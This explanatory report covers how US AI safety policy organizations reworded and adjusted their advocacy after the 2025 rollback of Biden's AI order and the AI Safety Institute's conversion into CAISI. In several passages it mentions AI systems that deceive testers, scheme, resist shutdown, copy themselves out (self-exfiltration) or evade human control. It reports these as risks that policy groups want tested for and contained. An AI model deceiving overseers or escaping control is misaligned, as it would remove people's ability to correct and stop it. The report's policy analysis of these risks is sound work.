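# How AI safety policy organizations adapted to the 2025 shift in US AI policy

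## US AI policy before and after January 2025, and the organizations affected

AI safety policy organizations are think tanks and advocacy groups that press governments to guard against severe harm from advanced AI. Their main concern is catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or comparable damage. This could come from misuse, where people use AI for cyberattacks or weapons, or from loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Most of the organizations' work deals with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American, build these models.

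From late 2023 to January 2025, these safety organizations did much of their Washington work through the executive branch. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and the Commerce Department had opened a small institute to test frontier models. Congress had passed no general AI law. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and over the next six months his administration rebuilt federal AI policy around competitiveness.

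### Executive Order 14110 and the AI Safety Institute

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can only use existing legal powers, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It was published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The text is 36 pages long and is based on eight principles, which cover safety, workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. Safety organizations cared most about section 4.

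Under that section, NIST, the standards agency inside the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, a structured effort to find flaws and dangerous behavior in an AI system. It also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Energy Department had to build tools for checking whether a model could help produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Commerce had to propose a rule requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

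The enforceable part was a reporting duty. The Commerce Department had to require every company developing a "dual-use foundation model" to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, what it was training, how it protected that work from intruders, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the model had done in red-team tests. Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense.

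The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. Federal policy therefore treated loss of control, along with weapons and hacking, as a reason for companies to report.

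Because officials could not easily tell in advance which models would fit that description, the order set provisional thresholds in computing power. A model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach the general model threshold. No publicly known model had used that much computing when Biden signed the order, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models. Section 4 did not let the government stop a company from training or releasing a model.

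The Biden administration launched the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 as an offshoot of its executive order on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips*. The institute was placed within NIST. Its job was to test advanced models and develop standards for them, and companies took part voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta agreed to help, but Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not, according to Meyer (2025) in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

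Small organizations with a few technical researchers and no voters behind them could accomplish a good deal through these two openings. NIST had to write guidelines quickly on questions that few civil servants had studied, so it asked outsiders for comments. The institute ran a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits, including METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. The institute also drew staff from such organizations. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human intentions. The reporting duty was expected to provide a regular look inside the companies, which no outside researcher could get alone.

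It was clear at the time that the reporting duty and the institute were vulnerable, because Congress had written neither into law and the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order.

### January to July 2025

Trump kept that promise on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110. Its opening paragraphs justify the revocations with complaints about diversity programs, immigration and climate policy, and do not mention AI. It also instructed the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda, including one on AI from October 2024. Trump gave his reason for revoking the AI order in a December order on state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025),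 which describes Biden's policy as an attempt "to paralyze this industry".

Executive Order 14179 replaced Biden's order three days after Trump revoked it. The new order fills less than two pages of the Federal Register (2025) and makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The word "safe" appears in it only in the title of Biden's order. Trump's advisers had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might obstruct the new policy. The agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan.

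The revocation did not abolish the institute, as Meyer pointed out, and it still had staff. But its work under the old order was now open to review by people whose instructions did not cover catastrophic risk.

Vice President JD Vance publicly set out the new policy on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, where the United States had announced its own AI Safety Institute. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) quotes him as saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (Mintz, 2025), a law firm's summary, lists the four priorities he named: making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and pursuing growth that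 benefits workers. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration, and a few days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Vance's speech did not change any rules, but Axios reported that observers took his remarks as a sign that the institute's focus would change even if it kept all its staff. Vance had also said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and the administration had not invited the institute's staff to Paris.

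For a while, the US AI Safety Institute looked likely to lose most of its staff. On 19 February, news broke that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 employees at NIST, which housed the institute. The targets were probationary staff, usually people in their first year, and these made up most of the institute's staff because it was barely a year old. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier. Meyer judged the institute "effectively done for". Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a safety organization, said the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI.

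The 3 March round of firings was much smaller than the mass firing that safety organizations had protested against. Axios (2025) reported that the administration fired 73 probationary employees at NIST, 42 of them in the offices that handle semiconductor subsidies, and no technical staff. That is about a seventh of the number people had feared. It excludes those who left by choice, including Kelly, so it probably understates the institute's losses in those months.

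On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In February, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, had already said he would reintroduce a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, a name that also left out "safety". The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) said that regulation and censorship had gone on too long "under the guise of national security" and that the center would be the industry's main point of contact in government.

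Under that statement, CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with developers, test models for capabilities that threaten national security, and help write voluntary standards. But its tests would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list of duties leaves out evasion of human control, which Biden's order had named alongside weapons and hacking. The closest duty is to look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of US adversaries.

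CAISI also gained work that Lutnick tied to competition. It would assess foreign models, track how the United States stood against other countries, and represent the country abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The new remit was narrower on the risks of American models but much wider on rivalry with other countries, although people often describe it simply as narrower.

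Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, presented the move as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). An opinion piece by Carvao (2025) of the Harvard Kennedy School described it as a turn from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness. The center's duties partly support each reading. The testing work did continue, though an advocacy group that wants the center to keep its staff has good reason to stress that. Carvao's reading better fits the text on which risks the testing was for.

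The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its foreword calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and most of the rest concerns deregulation, data centers, electricity and exports. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which provides the fullest outline of the plan, notes that it adopted many ideas from more than 10,000 public submissions, some of them from safety organizations.

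Those organizations found more in the plan than Vance's speech had led them to expect. It put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models, in partnership with developers, for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It proposed a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. It also proposed standards for responding to AI incidents and stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

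The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) praised the plan's passages on weapons risks, interpretability and CAISI's standards work. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) liked the sections on incident response and the reliability of military AI. Their approval is decent evidence that much of the field's research agenda had survived, but the plan contained hardly any obligations on companies for them to assess. CSET stressed that the key proposals were only proposals, limited to what federal agencies could do with their existing powers.

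### What ended, what was renamed and what survived

The compulsory part of Biden's policy ended when Trump revoked the order. Companies no longer had to tell the government about large training runs, security measures or test results, because Commerce had never finished the permanent reporting rule it proposed in September 2024. The Defense Production Act is still in place, and a later president could use it to require these reports again. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced Biden's two memoranda on agencies' own use and purchase of AI. Biden's separate order on AI infrastructure, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* dates to 14 January 2025, remained in force for six months after he left office, until Trump revoked it on the day the action plan came out.

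The voluntary part continued under other names. The institute became CAISI, still inside NIST, and its consortium appears in the action plan as the NIST AI Consortium. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, also remained, although the plan called for removing references to diversity, climate change and misinformation from it. According to CSET, the framework does not mention misinformation. In 2026 the administration signed new testing agreements with developers and renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

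The center survived, but it entered 2026 without a statute of its own. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee did not advance a bill by Obernolte to write the center into law until June 2026. What safety organizations had managed to keep therefore still depended on the goodwill of whoever ran the Commerce Department.

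State laws also survived, and they mattered more once the federal reporting duty was gone. The action plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to send federal money. This was a weaker tool than preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. An attempt in Congress to preempt state AI laws had just failed. Congress can preempt state rules by replacing them with a national standard, or it can bar states from acting and set no standard of its own.

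### The organizations and their money

How strongly the shift affected an organization depended a good deal on what it does and what tax law allows it to do. These organizations fall into roughly five types.

| Type | Examples | How it seeks influence | Usual legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research institute | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy; Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Reports, briefings for officials, comments on draft rules | Charity, section 501(c)(3) |
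| Legal institute | Institute for Law & AI; Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Legal analysis, advice on drafting laws, court briefs | Charity, section 501(c)(3) |
| Advocacy group | Americans for Responsible Innovation; Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbying of Congress and state legislatures, press work, coalitions | Social welfare organization, section 501(c)(4) |
| Campaign group | PauseAI US; ControlAI | Protests, petitions, volunteers who contact lawmakers | Varies |
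| Political committee | Jobs and Democracy PAC; Defending Our Values PAC | Advertising for and against candidates | Political organization, section 527 |

These categories are loose. The Georgetown center covers much more than catastrophic risk. In *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), the Center for AI Policy described itself as a research organization but named advocacy as one of its methods.

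Donors to a 501(c)(3) charity can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charity must stay out of election campaigns entirely, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. A charity can instead choose a fixed spending limit for lobbying, set on a sliding scale up to $1 million a year. Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation. Published research, comments on a NIST guideline, and talks with Commerce officials about testing usually fall outside that definition.

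That detail probably explains some of the field's habits before 2025. A charity could work on the executive branch without limit, and that was where it had opportunities to influence policy. Once those opportunities shrank or disappeared and the important decisions moved to Congress and state legislatures, the same charity had to watch how much it spent on lobbying.

A 501(c)(4) organization can lobby for its cause without limit. It can also support candidates, as long as this is not its main activity. Its donors cannot deduct their gifts, and the public usually does not learn their names. Some organizations therefore come in pairs. The Center for AI Safety, for example, is a research charity, and its Action Fund does the lobbying. The political committees in the table are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate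 their spending with them. Super PACs have to disclose their donors, but a donor can be a 501(c)(4) that does not disclose its own.

Much of the field's money comes from a few very rich people in technology. The largest funder is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It gave $55 million to start the Georgetown center in 2019 and has supported many of the research and legal institutes. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and also makes grants, owes most of its endowment to a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum.

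Because there are so few large donors, one refusal can force an organization to close. Lobbying is also harder to fund than research, since private foundations are not allowed to earmark grants for it. The Center for AI Policy, which had protested the cuts at NIST in February 2025, ran out of money and closed later that year.

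## From "safety" to "security": new wording in early 2025

In early 2025, several safety organizations began to justify their requests mainly on the grounds of national security and competition with China. Some of these arguments appeared in February, when news broke of planned firings at the US AI Safety Institute. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) that eliminating the institute would do nothing to make American AI companies more competitive. Fortune put the reaction of Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy under the heading "A gift to China". Both still talked about safety too.

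The record is fuller for March, when most of the safety organizations answered a request for comment from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. On 6 February the office had asked the public what its AI action plan should contain, in a Federal Register (2025) notice with a deadline of 15 March. The answers are easy to compare because the organizations wrote to the same reader about the same question within a few days of each other. They are weaker evidence of what the organizations believed, since anyone who writes to a White House picks arguments it might accept.

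### Britain's new name and the objection to it

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute while the organizations were still drafting. On 14 February, the Center for AI Policy reported in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that the institute would now deal only with deliberate harms: hacking, fraud, child sexual abuse and attacks with biological weapons. The institute had expressly ruled out work on bias and free speech.

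The center said people usually speak of safety when a thing might be faulty, such as an aircraft or a reactor, and of security when they fear an attack. (Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both.) It thought the wording had changed because policymakers increasingly treated technology as a form of national power, and because some people had come to think "AI safety" covered emotional harm, a highly partisan issue.

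The center would accept the name "American AI Security Institute" if American officials wanted it, and considered arguing about names a waste of time. But it objected to limiting the scope to misuse, which it compared to asking who an airplane's pilot is while ignoring whether the airplane is safe. It argued that AI systems had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down, and that people were likely to hand them more and more decisions. A malfunction in a water system, power grid, financial market or weapon could then be devastating even without an attack.

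### What the organizations asked the White House for

A month later, each organization had to decide how much of the faulty-airplane problem to mention to the Trump administration.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) sorted its 26 recommendations under national security, human flourishing and economic competitiveness, the three aims in Trump's January order. The first recommendation was to empower the AI Safety Institute to protect national security. The group said the institute could keep the White House informed about new dangers and test foreign models, such as China's DeepSeek R1, to find out how far ahead the United States was. Later, the group also defended the institute on commercial grounds, arguing that businesses will not rely on AI that makes major errors and that China had set up a counterpart with good staff.

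The group also wanted the government to make safeguards against weapons of mass destruction a condition of its contracts with leading developers. It proposed whistleblower protections and a voluntary channel for reporting dangerous or harmful behavior by AI. It judged that the most plausible catastrophic risks of the next four years were in biology and cybersecurity. The introduction addressed loss of control in one clause, about keeping powerful systems "under human control". The reporting channel would also have covered loss of control, though the group didn't use the term in describing it.

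The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), was more willing to give up the AI Safety Institute. It proposed an "AI Center of Excellence" inside NIST, which the government could create by restructuring, moving or replacing the existing body, as long as someone kept testing models, writing standards and working with developers. IAPS also said the government should value specialized capability over headcount, presumably with the staff cuts in mind. It justified these proposals by citing competition with China, whose models it estimated were about six months behind America's.

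Loss of control appears in this submission only in the technical lists. The institute recommended that NIST learn to test for abilities including "deception, scheming, and situational awareness", the last of which includes a model's knowledge that someone is testing it. In a table of research priorities, the row on cybersecurity for AI models lists protection against theft alongside the prevention of "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of its developer's computers. An official could approve every item without agreeing that a model might act against its makers. The passage that justifies national security testing mentions only malicious actors and foreign adversaries.

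The Center for AI Safety organized the best-known public warning about extinction from AI, a one-sentence statement in 2023, but its lobbying arm used quite different language in 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund summarized its advice as nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*, and did not mention loss of control. It took the three themes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by the center's founder Dan Hendrycks with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. (Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything.) The fund asked for tighter control of AI chips, offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals from high-risk AI projects, and stronger reporting requirements for American developers. It also suggested that the AI Safety Institute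 might turn to enforcing export controls, which would have taken it away from the testing that the other two groups were trying to save.

The Future of Life Institute made stronger demands than any in the three submissions above. Its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) open with a call to protect the presidency from losing power "to an out-of-control AI or rival authority". Under that heading, the institute asked for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, including any that can improve or copy themselves, and for a compulsory off-switch in all advanced AI. For the most capable systems, it wanted a dead-man's switch, which shuts a system down unless someone keeps renewing permission. The institute had usually warned about the danger to humanity, but here it warned that the president could lose power.

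The rest of the text is also tailored to its reader. The author, Jason Van Beek, had advised John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, for 20 years. The institute asked for a council of religious representatives under the White House Faith Office, a ban on AI capable of superhuman persuasion, and a Labor Department effort to track job losses state by state. In June 2024 the Future of Life Institute (2024) had addressed the Senate under headings such as liability, autonomous weapons, watermarking, national security and export controls. The first three are missing from the 2025 headings, and the presidency, religion and jobs are new. But the institute was already emphasizing national security and export controls before the election.

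The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest nonprofits working on AI risk, started furthest from the new US policy. In 2024 it described its objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* still told the White House that AI poses existential risks to humanity, but argued that its requests made sense whatever one thought of extinction. It asked for more expertise in government, coordination with China, limits on the spread of dangerous AI and, rather surprisingly for a group that wanted frontier development stopped, continued American technological leadership.

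MIRI kept its main demand. In May 2025 its researchers published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which calls on the US national security community to build the capability to halt dangerous AI work. They compared several courses the world might take and judged the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all except the one with an off switch and a halt. The campaign group ControlAI also kept the old vocabulary, introducing itself to the White House partly by citing its work on the risks of building superintelligence.

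The shift from "safety" to "security" varied by organization. Groups whose work depended on talking to officials moved loss of control into technical lists or left it out. Groups that were already calling for a halt kept loss of control prominent and looked for reasons that Republican officials could share.

### One organization before and after

The Center for AI Policy is the most useful example because its director publicly explained its choice of language. In its 2023 founding announcement, the center said it was telling policymakers explicitly that extinction risk motivated its proposals. It said governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and its proposed rules were meant to enable them to do so.

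Two days after the 2024 election, the center correctly predicted in *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024) that Biden's order would be repealed and that states would take more action. It expected national security and China to become central themes, but was itself still concerned with the rigor of "safety testing". By March its wording had changed, and its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) begins by strongly agreeing with the White House about American leadership, then calls today's AI "fundamentally insecure and unreliable". A press release a day later, *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025), made those audits the center's main recommendation.

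The center's policy changed much less than its wording. In an appeal to donors that spring, Green-Lowe described a plan that would require developers of the most advanced systems to hire private auditors, with a small government office that would check the audits and could block a release. The center had published this plan as a model bill in April 2024. A new edition in April 2025 relied more on private auditors and less on government agencies, to appeal more to Republicans. Of the dangers Green-Lowe most wanted the bill to address, only bioweapons were plainly a misuse problem. The others were "intelligence explosions" (AI that rapidly improves itself) and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose their influence to AI systems.

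Green-Lowe's reason for the wording was practical. When the center raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, congressional staff gave "blank stares" and soon ended the meeting. When it raised mandatory security audits, they invited it back, introduced it to more senior people and asked it to edit bills. He thought a worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better if anyone could enact and enforce one, but he saw no way for the center to bring one about.

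Green-Lowe was asking for money, so he had a strong reason to present his approach as a success. Much of the founding team had also left by then, so different people wrote the 2023 and 2025 texts, and the political shift may explain only part of the difference. Still, the choice of words depended on the reader. During the same months that the center wrote to the White House about audits and security, Green-Lowe wrote freely about misaligned superintelligence in his appeal to donors who already worried about AI.

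### How common the new wording was

Two teams analyzed all 10,068 comments. The more useful analysis for this question is *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that works on innovation policy. About 93 percent of the comments came from individuals, and nearly all of those were about copyright. IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the 721 comments that came from organizations.

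| Topic | Recommendations | Share of all 4,784 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 24% |
| Security | 721 | 15% |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | 13% |
| Export controls | 194 | 4% |

A recommendation could count under more than one topic. Think tanks focused more on security and export controls than other organizations did, and companies building frontier AI tended to avoid the topic of evidence of risks. IFP also found that commenters asked for much the same expert body under two names, a well-funded "AI Security Institute" under security and a hub of experts such as the AI Safety Institute under evidence of risks. These figures cover only one spring, and without a similar count from 2023 they cannot show how much anyone's recommendations had changed.

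Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, sorted the comments by worldview, again with an AI model. Each comment could get two of six labels, which included "Safety Advocate" and "National Security Hawk". They told the model to label a comment as hawkish if it stressed American leadership in international competition, giving export controls as an example. A safety organization that had adopted the new wording would fit that rule very well. In their own close reading of selected comments, they placed the AI company Anthropic in both groups. Their finding that safety advocates were a small coalition may therefore be partly a product of the wording. This also suggests a drawback of the security framing, since a reader who goes by vocabulary, whether a language model or a busy official, may not notice that the writer has concerns other than China.

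### What a security mandate leaves out

The Center for AI Policy objected that a security mandate would treat AI risk as only a matter of misuse. Whether that is true depends on the danger, and the objection can be roughly tested against the texts from early 2025.

| Danger | Who or what causes it | Place in a security mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons or cyberattacks made with AI | Criminals, terrorists, hostile states | Central |
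| Theft or sabotage of models | Foreign spies | Central |
| A model that deceives its testers or copies itself out | The model | Possible, as something to test for |
| Failure of AI that runs a grid or a market | Nobody intends it | Possible, as "reliability" |
| Gradual loss of human influence to AI | Nobody in particular | None |

The middle rows of the table count against the strongest version of the objection. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy included deception and self-exfiltration in a document about trust and adversaries, and they fit easily. To a security official, a model that tries to escape looks much like a spy on the staff. The July action plan later included Pentagon research on controlling AI systems, so an administration that disliked the word "safety" could still accept such work.

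But putting a topic on a research list does little to protect it. An agency with a short list of duties will start with those named in its mandate, and the duties Lutnick gave CAISI in June did not include work on AI evading human control. The center had warned about this in February.

The security framing limits the remedies an organization can propose more than the topics it can raise. Guarding the technology and staying ahead are natural responses to the danger that an enemy gets hold of AI. But if the system itself is the danger, someone has to be able to stop the American company building it, which in a race looks like helping the other side. The framing leaves room for some duties on American companies, such as the Action Fund's reporting requirements or the Center for AI Policy's audits, but very little for a halt. The Future of Life Institute could ask for a moratorium only by presenting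 the AI itself as a rival to the president.

The narrowing also began before Trump took office. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and other senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bill on frontier AI. Green-Lowe complained that it dealt only with misuse for weapons of mass destruction, and not with AI at odds with human values. The center endorsed it anyway. In the center's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, Kraus listed it among the bills that Congress should pass without delay.

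### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The newsletter issue that carried this list was the center's last. In his appeal, written between the April revision of the model bill and the center's second anniversary in June, Green-Lowe had said that the center would have to shut down unless it found new money within 30 days. Kraus then announced that it was closing for lack of funding, in an issue that mentions quarterly results Nvidia published in late May. The center therefore stopped normal work around the end of May or early June 2025, some weeks before the action plan came out.

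Green-Lowe said the immediate reason was that the center's traditional donors would not pay for it to continue. He blamed a wider tendency among people who worry about AI to fund research and neglect advocacy. His account also includes facts that might have made a donor hesitate. The four founders were volunteers with no political experience, and much of that team quit soon after the first professionals arrived. The center did not reach its full staff of ten until January 2025.

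The organization had done a lot for its size. Green-Lowe counted 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, and three offices had accepted its edits to their bills. None of those bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. The closure was the donors' decision, and by his account congressional staff were still asking for proposals, so it does not show that the security wording failed.

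The closure changed who was left to make the argument. Green-Lowe said the center was one of very few organizations able and willing to openly ask for mandatory safety standards. He thought Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy were better placed to push for moderate measures, such as funding for NIST. Both were among the organizations that had said the least about loss of control in March.

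### Requests that reappeared in the action plan

Several of the March requests resemble measures in the plan that the White House published in July. Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked the government to keep and strengthen its rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and the plan included a screening requirement. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had proposed that the government and AI developers share information about cyber threats. The plan announced an information-sharing center on AI threats to critical infrastructure, which Joe O'Brien of IAPS welcomed as close to something the institute's researchers had recommended earlier. Both organizations had wanted the government to test frontier models for national security risks. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) lists the plan's section on those tests first.

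Some of the resemblances are superficial. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the AI Safety Institute to test Chinese models in order to measure America's lead. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* does task CAISI with evaluating Chinese models, but for Communist Party talking points and censorship. The group had also wanted to use federal contracts to make developers guard against weapons of mass destruction. The White House instead used such contracts to demand models free of "top-down ideological bias". The plan did not include the mandatory audits, the moratorium or the compulsory off-switches.

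Even a close match does not prove that a submission had any effect. Many people asked for the same things. IFP's clusters include many requests for model testing, incident reporting and a strong expert body, and Carvão and colleagues noted that Anthropic also wanted to preserve the AI Safety Institute. A request from a company that the government needs as a partner may well have had more influence than one from a think tank. The administration also had its own preferences. IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, compared the comments with the plan and found that the White House went further on data center permits than commenters had suggested. Some requests, including the one on DNA screening, were to keep an existing policy.

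There is also no paper trail showing whether the plan drew on these organizations' proposals. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy stated on the first page of its submission that the government could reuse the text without attribution. Drafts of the plan, or testimony from the officials who wrote it, could answer the question. Without them, the best evidence would be a request in the plan that only one organization is likely to have made. The White House adopted none of three such requests: the institute's proposal for a rapid-response council called REACT, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's suggestion that the AI Safety Institute enforce export controls, and the Future of Life Institute's proposal for a religious council.

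## China and the case for chip export controls

Safety organizations had to reword little of their case for chip export controls. Many members of Congress already wanted to keep advanced AI chips out of China because they feared Chinese power. Many people in the safety field shared that goal, though their fear was of AI itself, so both groups could support the same bill.

Chips are a bottleneck in AI development. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialized processors. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and they are made in Taiwan by factories that depend on machines from a few suplliers, such as ASML in the Netherlands. Processors are also physical goods that customs officers can intercept, unlike new training methods.

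The safety field had also helped create the policy, well before it needed Republican allies. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing reporting by WIRED, traces much of the groundwork to a few people whose careers overlapped at Georgetown's CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, which was CSET's founding donor and is Transformer's main funder, also funded RAND, another research institute that influenced the policy.

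### Why a longer lead might reduce risk

The usual argument for chip export controls is that a longer lead over China gives American companies more time to test their models. A company that holds back a model for more testing may lose first place if Chinese developers are three months behind, but has time to wait if they are two years behind. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a more ambitious version, in which allied democracies build AI quickly while denying their rivals key chips. Authoritarian countries could then share in the economic benefits if they became democracies, or face a stronger military if they did not.

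A longer lead over China lets American companies be more careful, but after Trump revoked the federal reporting duty, no federal rule required them to spend any of the extra time on safety. The argument that export controls give companies time for safety therefore works best together with domestic rules, which the administration opposed.

Chips could also give governments leverage for an international agreement. A treaty to pause or limit frontier AI would need a way to detect violations, and large clusters of chips are easier to find than software. Chips that report their location would help catch smugglers now and could help treaty inspectors later. If the countries that make the chips joined the treaty, they could stop supplying any state that refused to join. This argument for chip controls applies even for people who don't want the United States to win an AI race.

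### *Superintelligence Strategy* and its critics

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) tries to fit chips into a complete security policy. It names three threats: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. Its strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

The case for deterrence is that rivals have reason to stop a state from building superintelligence, whether they expect the project to succeed or fail. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons faster than anyone could respond, perhaps including ways to locate every nuclear submarine or shoot down every missile, which would leave its rivals unable to retaliate. If the state instead lost control of its system, its rivals would be in danger too.

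They also have the means, since hackers can quietly degrade a training run and missiles can destroy a data center. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, names the energy supply as another likely target. A government that understands this should expect rivals to sabotage any rapid push for superintelligence, and so should not attempt one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and give outsiders some view into them.

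Nonproliferation mainly targets terrorists. Governments would track high-end chips much as they track fissile material, protect model weights from theft, and give companies incentives to block malicious use. Competitiveness covers military AI, domestic chip factories in case of a crisis over Taiwan, laws for AI agents, and ways to cope with rapid automation. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's center, urged policymakers to adopt the whole package, which it called the "most implementable approach yet" to national security in the age of AI.

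*Superintelligence Strategy* gives weaker support to the argument that chip controls buy time than its place in the chip debate suggests. If controls gave the United States a decisive lead, rivals would see the kind of bid for dominance that, under the paper's theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), they would sabotage. The paper's summary presents chip tracking as a way to keep chips from rogue actors, which only partly supports hawks who want to keep China permanently behind.

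Critics concentrated on the comparison with nuclear weapons. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney pointed out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since everyone can tell when a nuclear attack has happened, while AI development has no such moment. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compared the paper to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for a moratorium that its members would enforce, if necessary, by bombing a rogue data center. Yudkowsky's plan assumes that outsiders can see dangerous progress coming in time to stop it, and MAIM seems to assume the same.

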